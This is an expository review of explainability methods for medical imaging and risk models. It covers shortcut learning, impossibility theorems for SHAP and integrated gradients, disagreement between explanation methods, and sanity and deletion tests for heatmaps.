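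An engineer who does not suspect the tag may only look at images without one. On these images, three of the methods produced heatmaps that were only weakly similar between the two networks (0.35 to 0.39), while the fourth scored 0.75. The low scores mean that the shortcut did change the heatmaps, but the engineer would have had no clean network to compare them with and no way to know what the difference meant. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. This matters for real X-rays because Zech and colleagues found that many parts of an image, not just a label in the corner, helped to identify the hospital.

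Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw either heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced an output, or scores from a concept test, which measures how strongly a network responds to a feature the user names. The researchers warned half the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

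| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the faulty model, as Adebayo and colleagues conclude. But the heatmaps and the concept test, unlike predictions alone, did make participants more doubtful about the faulty model than about the clean one. A rating of 3 might prompt someone to investigate, though it would be a poor safeguard if the hospital then bought the model anyway. With a warning, only participants who used the concept test rejected the faulty model.

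Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network behind it uses a shortcut. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, trained the classifier on 70 of each, and tested it on the rest. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right about 72% to 83% of the time when given heatmaps and 80% to 89% when given influential training images, compared with 50% for random guessing.

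The explanations therefore contained the information, although often in a form that people could not see. A hospital could not easily use this result, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks whose faults were already known. To build such a classifier for a real X-ray network, developers would first need to guess which shortcut to plant.

### External validation and subgroup testing

External validation can reveal a problem even when nobody suspects a particular shortcut. Zech and colleagues' network did worse in Indiana, which could have been because it relied on hospital labels, or because the patients or the way staff labelled the images differed. The researchers needed the further experiment with altered pneumonia rates to identify a cause.

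Testing can also miss a real fault if too few of the patients have the disease. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Zech and colleagues also tested two networks, each trained on a single hospital system. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but with so few cases the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

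Subgroup testing, which measures performance separately for different groups of patients, can find some shortcuts without data from a new hospital. The network that scored 0.931 on both systems together scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, because recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from one system. Splitting the test results by hospital would have shown that the combined figure was inflated.

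The choice of measure matters too. In the earlier hypothetical group of 100 patients, staff used a portable scanner for 45 of the 50 with pneumonia and 5 of the 50 without, and the model flagged every portable scan and no others. Its accuracy is 90% for both portable and other scans, so a report of accuracy by scanner would look reassuring. But the model flags all five healthy patients who had portable scans and misses all five sick patients who did not. Developers would find the fault only if they counted false positives and false negatives separately for each type of scanner.

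They would also have to think of splitting the patients by scanner, and the records would have to include the scanner type. Subgroup testing has much the same weakness as the explanations that Adebayo and colleagues tested, since both work best when someone already has a suspicion. The two methods can complement each other. A bright scanner marker on a few heatmaps is weak evidence by itself, but it gives developers a reason to split the results by scanner, or to alter the marker and see whether the score changes.

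A shortcut that works at every test site is harder to catch, as in the earlier example of patients' posture. Even a successful trial could miss it, so hospitals need to keep monitoring a model after they adopt it.

London discusses a real case in which a network that predicted pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction matched the records, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. This pattern was probably common to many hospitals, and external validation at any hospital with the same practice would have confirmed the prediction. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

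London replies that the network was right about the risk under existing care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for a different decision. Developers should test a model on the decision it will inform. A trial of sending home patients it rated low-risk would have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after some of them had died. Someone who read the asthma rule beforehand could have prevented the trial from starting in that form. In this case, it seems better to understand the model before testing it.

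### Reasons for one patient

Testing also does not solve the problem Grote raised: a good overall record may not hold for a particular patient. Suppose the five healthy people with portable scans in the hypothetical group all had broken hips, and nobody with pneumonia did. The model's flags would still be right 90% of the time, but they would be wrong for every patient with a broken hip. If a woman with a broken hip asked her doctor why she needed antibiotics, quoting the 90% would be a poor answer.

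Blackman and Veerapen report a similar point from critics of the drug comparison. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows which facts about her patient led her to choose it, so she can reconsider if he is much older than anyone in the trials. With a black box, she doesn't know which facts mattered. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can still compare her patient with the people in the model's training data. That would help with age or ethnicity, but it would help the woman with the broken hip only if somebody had already thought to record why each patient had a portable scan. A faithful explanation that showed the model was relying on the scanner marker would help her at once, although Adebayo and colleagues' results give her doctor little reason to expect one from a heatmap.

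Much of what a patient needs to know does not depend on the model's reasons. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable model that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Neither the prediction nor an explanation of it can settle which doctor is right. The parents need to hear the risks of each choice and say which they would rather take.

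Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability justifies believing an output but is not enough to justify acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this distinction in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear black-box algorithms.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who receives scarce treatment. Their example is a model that estimates kidney damage, used to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who is refused a machine has a claim to know the rule and that it was the same for everyone, and the model's accuracy across the population does not satisfy that claim. In such cases they would use an interpretable model from the outset, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because a post-hoc explanation could give the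 patient a reason other than the one that decided his case.

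## Can a short explanation pin down a complex model?

A patient who is refused a dialysis machine may receive an explanation that is correct in every detail and still be unable to tell whether a slightly better blood result would have changed the outcome. Rudin argued informally that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong for some patients. Two groups of researchers have since proved results about what a reader can infer from an error-free explanation about the model's outputs for other inputs. If the model is flexible enough, the reader may be unable to infer anything about them.

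### Two models with the same attribution

Two hypothetical models predict risk from a single blood marker, x, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across patients. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 1.4 − x when x is between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.45 otherwise. One man has a marker value of 0.7.

| Marker | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
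| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Both models give the man a score of 0.7, and both have an average output of 0.5. For Model A this is obvious. Model B averages 0.7 over the fifth of patients between 0.6 and 0.8 and gives everyone else 0.45, so its overall average is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.5

When there is only one feature, SHAP gives it the whole difference between a patient's score and the average, so the marker's attribution is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in both models. But if the man's marker rises to 0.75, his score goes up in Model A and down in Model B.

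A doctor who sees a score of 0.7 and an attribution of +0.2 can't tell which model produced them. She may well take the plus sign to mean that a higher marker value would raise the score, which is wrong for Model B. The attribution is correct, but it measures how far the marker puts this man's score above the average patient's, and she wanted to know what would happen to his score if the marker changed.

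The sign of the attribution can mislead her even with Model A. A patient whose marker is 0.3 gets an attribution of −0.2, although raising his marker would raise his score. She could recover the slope by dividing the attribution by the difference between his marker and the average (−0.2 / −0.2 = 1), but only if she knew that the model was a straight line.

### Why SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing

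Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem affects every attribution method with two common properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the patient's score minus the average score over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f

An attribution method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear.

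In the blood marker example, completeness alone means that a method must return 0.2 for both models. Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models with many features. If a developer adds the same function of age to Models A and B, age gets the same attribution in each and the marker still gets 0.2. A longer list of attributions therefore doesn't help the doctor work out how the model responds to the marker.

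The example needs a small change for integrated gradients, which adds up slopes and is complete only for models without jumps. Model B jumps at 0.6 and 0.8. A developer could replace each jump with a steep ramp 0.05 wide and lower the flat parts from 0.45 to about 0.433. This would keep the average at 0.5 and change nothing between 0.6 and 0.8. The calculation also has to average over many baseline values, as SHAP does. With only one baseline value, the two models would need the same output at that value instead of the same average, which is no harder to arrange.

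Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a test, much like a medical one. The reader must use the attributions to decide whether a model has some property, such as an output that rises when a given marker rises slightly. Sensitivity is how often she correctly answers yes for a model that has the property, and specificity is how often she correctly answers no for a model that lacks it. Both are worst-case figures, measured on the models for which she is right least often. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers yes 60% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.4, and the two add up to 1 for anyone who guesses this way, whatever the percentage. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading complete and linear attributions can bring the total above 1.

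Models A and B both give a score of 0.7 and an attribution of 0.2, but the correct answer is yes for Model A and no for Model B. Suppose a reader's rule leads her to answer yes with probability p whenever she sees those values. She is right about Model A with probability p and about Model B with probability 1 − p. Her sensitivity can't exceed p and her specificity can't exceed 1 − p, so their sum can't exceed 1, whatever rule she uses.

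The proof needs a class of models flexible enough to contain pairs like this one. It also needs a baseline that includes values some distance from the patient's own, because Model B makes up the difference in the average at those values. Neural networks easily meet the first condition, and a baseline of ordinary patients meets the second.

The same argument applies to whether a model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a watermark on an X-ray, which a developer would want the model to ignore. A large attribution doesn't prove that changing the watermark would change the score. If Model B's output were a constant 0.7 for marker values between 0.6 and 0.8, the man's marker would still get an attribution of 0.2, though a small change in it wouldn't affect the output. An attribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, either. Model A's attribution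 is zero for a patient whose marker is at 0.5, yet its output changes with every change in his marker.

The theorem measures each rule on its worst case, so it doesn't show how often a reader would go wrong in practice. Many risks in medicine fall and then rise again, as in Model B. Both low and high blood potassium are dangerous, for example. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that even for one very simple class of models, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. When they tested networks trained on eight datasets, inferences from the attributions were again close to random guessing. These tests matter more to a hospital than the theorem does, because nobody had designed the networks to make the attributions fail.

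The plain gradient avoids this failure. At the man's value, it is 1 for Model A and −1 for Model B, so it correctly distinguishes them for tiny changes. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. How far a reader can rely on it beyond tiny changes depends on what else she knows about the model.

### Explanations that narrow down other predictions

Günther and colleagues take up that question for several kinds of explanation at once. They start from what the reader already knows, perhaps that the model is a decision tree or a smooth function, and call the set of all such functions F. Learning the patient's score lets her discard every function that would have given a different score. Seeing the explanation lets her discard those that would have produced a different explanation. If f is the real model, x₀ is the patient and E is the explanation, the two remaining sets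 are

F_predict = functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = functions g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

Suppose we draw some other patients at random and, for each set, list every combination of predictions that its functions could give them. The explanation is informative if the second list has some chance of being shorter than the first. Otherwise, it tells the reader nothing about those patients that she couldn't already infer from the score.

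Some faithful explanations fail to meet even this low standard. An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but adds nothing. The gradient of a decision tree is a less obvious example. A tree's output is constant between its cut-offs, so the gradient is almost always zero, and the reader learns only that no cut-off falls exactly on the patient's values. This excludes some trees, but for each of them there is another tree, with the cut-off moved slightly, that is not excluded and makes the same predictions for the patient and everyone in the sample.

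Günther and colleagues prove the following results for tabular data. They include anchors alongside more familiar methods. An anchor is a rule, such as "marker above 0.6 and age over 70", where most patients who meet the rule get the same label as the patient whose label is being explained.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a bounded gradient; any polynomial | a function with bounded gradient and curvature; a polynomial of bounded degree and coefficients |
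| SHAP | a tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, one per feature | a tree of bounded depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of bounded depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | a tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | a tree of bounded depth; a function with a known maximum rate of change, if the counterfactual's score is reported too |
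| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

The gradient result is easiest to see with a model that oscillates, such as x − 0.001 × sin(2000(x − 0.7)), with the angle in radians. This model never differs from Model A by more than 0.001, which few laboratories could detect, and it gives the man the same score of 0.7. Yet its gradient at 0.7 is −1 instead of 1. That gradient is correct, but the score stops falling before the marker has risen by 0.001.

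A limit on the size of the gradient wouldn't help, because this function's gradient always stays between −1 and 3. The trouble is how quickly it changes. Suppose the reader also knows that the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, is never more than 5. If the gradient at 0.7 is 1, then raising the marker by 0.2 must change the output by between

0.2 − (5/2) × 0.2² = 0.1 and 0.2 + (5/2) × 0.2² = 0.3

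so she can be certain that the score rises. A developer could also report a radius around the patient within which the gradient changes only slowly. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes a gradient informative even when no such limit holds for the rest of the model.

SHAP uses much more of the model than a gradient does, so its failure is more surprising. A patient's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the patient. If the measurements are precise enough, no other real patient shares one. A tree of unlimited depth can then isolate each of a thousand other patients in a small region of inputs and assign them any scores. As long as a change elsewhere keeps the average the same, the first patient's SHAP values do not change. A tree with three levels of splits has at most 2³ = 8 different outputs, so it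 can't isolate that many patients. For shallow trees, SHAP values therefore do rule out some combinations of predictions.

SHAP should do best on additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, because it recovers each feature's contribution relative to that contribution's average. But it is still uninformative if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. Models A and B are the simplest additive models, and SHAP's values are correct for both, yet the doctor can't use them to tell the models apart.

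Features that always move together cause a further problem. Suppose each record lists the patient's weight in two columns that always agree. The usual way of computing SHAP mixes values from different patients, so it runs the model on people who weigh 60 kg in one column and 90 kg in the other. Changing the model's outputs for these impossible patients can change the SHAP values without changing the prediction for any real patient. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is uninformative in a simplified version of this case, where the outputs are constant within each cell of a grid and have a known average. If the data fill the whole space, SHAP is informative for functions on the same grid.

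Counterfactuals do better when the software finds the nearest one. With a threshold of 0.5, the closest marker value that would clear the man is just under 0.5 in Model A and just outside the range from 0.6 to 0.8 in Model B. If a doctor knows that this value is the closest, she also knows that the model flags everyone whose marker is closer to his than that. Most software finds a close value without guaranteeing that it is the closest. The doctor then knows the label at that value but has no basis for expecting the same label right beside it.

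If we know a limit on how fast the score can change, called a Lipschitz bound, we can use a counterfactual to draw some conclusions about nearby values. Suppose the score can change by at most 2 for each unit of the marker, and a counterfactual scores 0.1 below the threshold. Then every value less than 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 away from it is also below the threshold. The bound has to be fairly tight to be useful. If the score could change by 1,000 per unit, the guaranteed range would shrink to 0.0001.

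### What "uninformative" leaves open

"Uninformative" in this technical sense is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the definition counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. An anchor that holds for 95% of the patients it describes is uninformative for trees of any depth, since any particular three patients might all be exceptions. But if a doctor picks three of the patients it describes at random, the chance that all of them are exceptions is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. Most doctors would find the anchor useful.

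The same reservation applies to the theorem that collecting more explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues show that if one gradient, SHAP explanation or ordinary counterfactual is uninformative, any finite number of them is too, because a flexible enough function can satisfy them all and still do anything elsewhere. Their theorem is about certainty, and they leave a version for high probability to future work. A developer who sees the same scanner marker in hundreds of explanations still has some evidence that it matters.

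The unrestricted classes also include functions more complex than any network a hospital would use, since a trained network has a fixed number of weights and its function can bend only finitely many times. But this helps a reader only if someone can state a useful limit for that network, and explanations rarely come with one. Günther and colleagues regard explanations as reasonable aids for exploring data or debugging code. They do not conclude that explanations are wrong, but they worry about their use where people expect reliable conclusions. For example, they point out that a doctor may read SHAP values as a guide to what would happen if she treated the highlighted factor.

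The negative results hold even when the developer acts in good faith. A dishonest developer can also design a model so that its explanations look harmless.

Günther and colleagues conjecture informally that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. "Simple" here refers to limited curvature, so a simple model need not be interpretable. A smooth function of 200 laboratory results may satisfy the limit and still be impossible for anyone to read. Developers could therefore keep a network opaque but train it to change slowly as its inputs change, which would give a gradient some meaning beyond a single point. Günther and colleagues cite image experiments in which people could often interpret the gradients of networks trained to resist small disturbances, while the gradients of ordinary networks were often noisy. They have not yet extended their theorems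 to images or text.

### Several explanations of the same output

Developers often run several methods on the same output and get conflicting results. This can happen even when no method has made an error, as with Model B. At the man's value, the model's gradient is −1 and its SHAP attribution is +0.2. A straight line fitted to the model over the whole range from 0 to 1, which is roughly what LIME does with a very wide neighbourhood, has a slope of about +0.11. A line fitted only between 0.6 and 0.8 has a slope of −1. All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and the screen doesn't show what each one measures.

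Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study of conflicts between explanation methods, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, which they did not consider comparable between methods.

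The team then compared six methods in pairs on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods looked more alike when the researchers counted how many of the top five features two lists shared, but this is weak evidence of agreement because any two lists of five features chosen from seven must share at least three.

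Agreement also depended on what counted as a feature. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many slightly noisy copies of an image, are gradient methods that score individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

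Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, applied 12 explanation methods to 90 neural networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The networks were accurate, with an average AUC above 0.95 for each of the nine diagnoses. Yet correlations between heatmaps from different mathematical families of methods were uniformly low, and even among methods that measure from a baseline they ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. The researchers conclude that the methods measure different quantities and are not interchangeable, and that there is no agreed way to choose one for a given task.

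The researchers' own tests did not settle which method is best. When they altered the 30% of each ECG that SmoothGrad marked as most important, the networks' AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. When they did the same with Grad-CAM, the AUC fell only to 0.92, so the networks evidently relied on much that Grad-CAM did not mark. But SmoothGrad's heatmaps kept some of their original pattern after the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, which suggests that part of the pattern came from the ECG and not from anything the network had learned.

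Results also vary between prediction tasks. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across all patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was about 0.11. Some disagreement is expected because permutation importance describes the model's accuracy over a whole population. But in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME ranked the same three features highest: how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, diabetes, and age. The paper treats this agreement as strong evidence that these are the core predictors whatever the method. Agreement does make it less likely that the result is an artifact of one method, but it doesn't show how the model would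 respond if a patient's values changed, because different methods can miss the same thing. For example, every complete method gives the marker 0.2 in both Model A and Model B.

Different explanation methods can even all give importance to a feature that has no statistical connection with the disease. Suppose a model estimates a lesion's density by subtracting the background's brightness from the lesion's, to cancel out differences in exposure. Background brightness is unrelated to the disease, but the estimate depends on it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to such variables. These explanations describe the model accurately, and a doctor would be mistaken only if she took background brightness for a sign of disease.

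*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between methods applied to one model from disagreement between models. It compares models that make the same predictions and examines why their attributions still differ. Arends and colleagues found such differences among ten ECG networks trained on the same data for the same diagnosis, but with different random starting weights. The average correlation between the networks' heatmaps ranged from 0.29 to 0.82, depending on the explanation method. The researchers count this against the methods, but it may also mean that the networks had learned to use different parts of the ECG, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Either way, one network's heatmap is poor evidence about the disease or about the next version of the software.

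### Asking the model directly

A patient who wants to contest a decision may have only the explanation to go on, but a hospital can usually run the model again. A doctor who wants to know how the output would change if the man's marker rose to 0.75 can enter that value. Model A returns 0.75 and Model B returns 0.65, so one extra run is enough to answer the question that the attribution left open. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach. Once the question is defined precisely, running the model repeatedly can answer it better than using a complex attribution method.

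A model with ten features needs roughly 20,000 runs by one estimate, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out an exhaustive check of every pixel in a scan. Answering a looser question takes fewer runs. If 59 random small changes to a patient's record all raise the score, a developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such changes raise it, because otherwise the chance of 59 rises in a row would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. The number of changes needed doesn't depend on how many features the record has.

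Günther and colleagues' argument still partly applies to runs of the model. An unrestricted function could behave differently between the values that the developer tried, so her conclusions are probable rather than certain. She also has to choose changes that could occur in a real patient. If a record contains two identical entries for the patient's weight, raising only one would show how the model treats a record that no patient will ever have.

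## Do heatmaps show what a medical image model used?

Changing one input to see how a model's output changes is harder when the input is a scan. A developer can type in a new value for a blood marker, but not for an opacity. Many developers instead draw a heatmap and assume that the network used the bright region. That assumption is hard to check because nobody has a record of what the network used. With older software, developers chose the features themselves. DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that the M1000 ImageChecker, a mammography aid that American regulators approved in 1998, was programmed to look for clusters of at least three bright spots and for lines radiating from a common point. A trained network comes with no such specification, so researchers have had to test heatmaps indirectly.

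### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that doesn't change can't be describing it. Arends and colleagues also ran this test on their electrocardiogram networks.

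Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap however many layers they randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but their sizes still traced the outline of a bird in one photograph, so a viewer could easily think the heatmap had barely changed. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which keeps the object's shape visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

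The researchers also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still produced sensible-looking highlights of the handwritten digits. The medical equivalent would be a heatmap that stayed the same after someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses of all the CT scans, which could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, also produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps.

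Passing this test proves little, because a program that turned the weights into random static would also pass, since new weights would give new static. Failing is more serious, but whether a method fails also depends on the images. If a picture has only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce heatmaps of that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and let only one of them determine the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its heatmaps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random one. On these images, the test gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

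### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the randomisation test to chest X-rays and added three more tests, which compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings of the disease, with heatmaps from a second training of the same network, and with heatmaps from a network of a different design. They used 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung, and 14,863 for pneumonia. Each of the eight heatmap methods failed at least one of the four tests.

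The researchers compared each heatmap with a radiologist's marking by treating each pixel's brightness in the heatmap as a prediction that the pixel belonged to the diseased area. They scored the heatmap by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect heatmap. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the heatmap highlights.

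| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training and validation markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the heatmaps. It compares them with an average of past markings, which is the same picture for every patient and uses neither the diagnostic network nor the patient's X-ray. Only XRAI, which builds a heatmap out of whole regions of the image, did significantly better than this average. For pneumonia, two of the smoothed methods matched the markings better when the network had random weights than when it was fully trained.

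XRAI located disease best, but it failed the randomisation test on both sets of X-rays, so the results don't establish that its heatmaps came from what the network had learned. It may have done well partly because it follows the visible boundaries in an X-ray, which don't change when the network's weights are randomised.

Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed Arun and colleagues' test, which used a different threshold. A method passed if randomising the network changed the heatmap at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Chest X-rays resemble one another much more than photographs of birds and coffee cups do, which may have made the test easier to pass. A pass is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states its threshold.

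The repeated trainings are also difficult to interpret. On a scale where 1 means identical, heatmaps from two trainings of the same pneumothorax network scored between 0.176 and 0.643, depending on the method. Two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.976. As with the electrocardiogram networks, low agreement may only mean that the two networks learned different signs. High agreement also proves little, because an edge detector would score 1 without using either network. XRAI, the most repeatable method, was among those that failed the randomisation test.

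### When a heatmap misses the disease

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021; journal version 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with two radiologists' outlines of ten findings on a set of test X-rays. Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so a separate group outlined the same findings to help establish how closely a heatmap should be expected to match. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods.

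Grad-CAM still did worse than the second group of radiologists. A hit meant that the brightest point of the heatmap, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 43.2%), and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, probably in part because its grid is coarse. The 14-by-14 grid covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is roughly 140 pixels across. On consolidation, however, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the reference outlines more than the second group's outlines did.

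The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point lay on the device only 35.7% of the time. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to follow a thin tube. The networks may also have inferred the tube's presence from something else in the image, such as signs that the patient was very ill, in which case a faithful heatmap should miss the tube.

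Saporta and colleagues explain why outlines can't settle the matter. They imagine two models that both classify every image correctly, one by using the disease and the other by using a confounder. They also imagine two heatmap methods, only one of which reports what a model used. Applied to pneumonia and the scanner marker, the possibilities are:

| | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
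| Model uses the opacity | Highlights the opacity | May miss the opacity |
| Model uses the marker | Highlights the marker | May highlight anything, including the opacity |

In the bottom-left case, the model is bad, and the heatmap misses the opacity because it accurately shows what the model used. Heatmaps are supposed to reveal this kind of failure. In the top-right case, the model is sound but the heatmap is wrong, so a hospital that trusted the heatmap would reject a good model. Saporta and colleagues call this their "nightmare scenario". The two cases can look the same to someone using the model.

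The case in the bottom right of the table, where a bad heatmap happens to land on the disease, is just as troubling. A method that always highlighted the places where pneumonia usually occurs would hit many opacities, whatever the model had used. The average marking in Arun and colleagues' experiment did this and outscored most of the real methods.

Comparing a heatmap with outlines is a good test of whether it can show a doctor where the disease is. If that is all a hospital wants, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease, which did better in their experiment. To find out whether a heatmap is faithful, researchers need to test the network itself. Innani and colleagues make a similar distinction in pathology between "causal validity", which is whether changing a highlighted feature changes the prediction, and "causability", which is whether the explanation gives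 an expert a clinically meaningful understanding. They point out that one doesn't guarantee the other.

### Deleting and restoring regions

A deletion test removes parts of the image, starting where the heatmap is brightest, and reruns the network after each removal. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the score curve. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores parts in the same order, so a faithful heatmap should give a large area.

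In the invented pneumonia model, the man's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 in one step with a heatmap that ranked the scanner marker first, but only to 0.6 with one that ranked the opacity first. The first heatmap correctly does better on the test, although most radiologists would find the second more convincing.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) used both tests on networks that classified blood cells and breast ultrasound images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and calculates "attention" weights that control how much each patch draws on the others. The paper compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights from all the layers and uses gradients to pick out those that favour a particular class.

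They report that Grad-CAM did better on all four transformers, but their figures contain exceptions. On blood cells, Grad-CAM did clearly better for the DINO network, with a deletion score of 0.27 against 0.36 (lower is better) and an insertion score of 0.75 against 0.45 (higher is better). For the Swin network, it did worse on both measures, with 0.82 against 0.60 for deletion and 0.52 against 0.56 for insertion.

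Barekatain and Glocker also suggest considering explanation quality when choosing a network. DINO had the best scores with Grad-CAM, but on ultrasound it was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 89.7% for Swin. That seems like a lot of accuracy to give up for a better deletion score, which may not reflect a better explanation. Some networks may lose confidence faster than others no matter which part of the image is removed. Deleting patches in random order would have helped show how much of DINO's advantage came from this.

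*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested heatmaps by restoring parts of chest X-rays and tracking the network's score. On this measure, a random mask scored 0.683, above Grad-CAM at 0.594 and below the best method at 0.735. The study advises caution with the measure because the Grad-CAM heatmaps looked more focused than these results implied. But how focused a heatmap looks is a matter of plausibility, so it's a poor reason to doubt a test of faithfulness. A better reason may be that a compact heatmap first reveals one patch in an otherwise empty picture, and the network may never have seen anything like that, whereas a random mask soon reveals fragments of the whole chest.

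### How the masking changes the result

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined this problem with 1,022 breast MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They trained a transformer on 792 samples and used 116 to test seven heatmap methods. The transformer classified only 57% of the test samples correctly. A heatmap should be faithful even to a poor model, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the researchers accept that the methods might rank differently on a better model.

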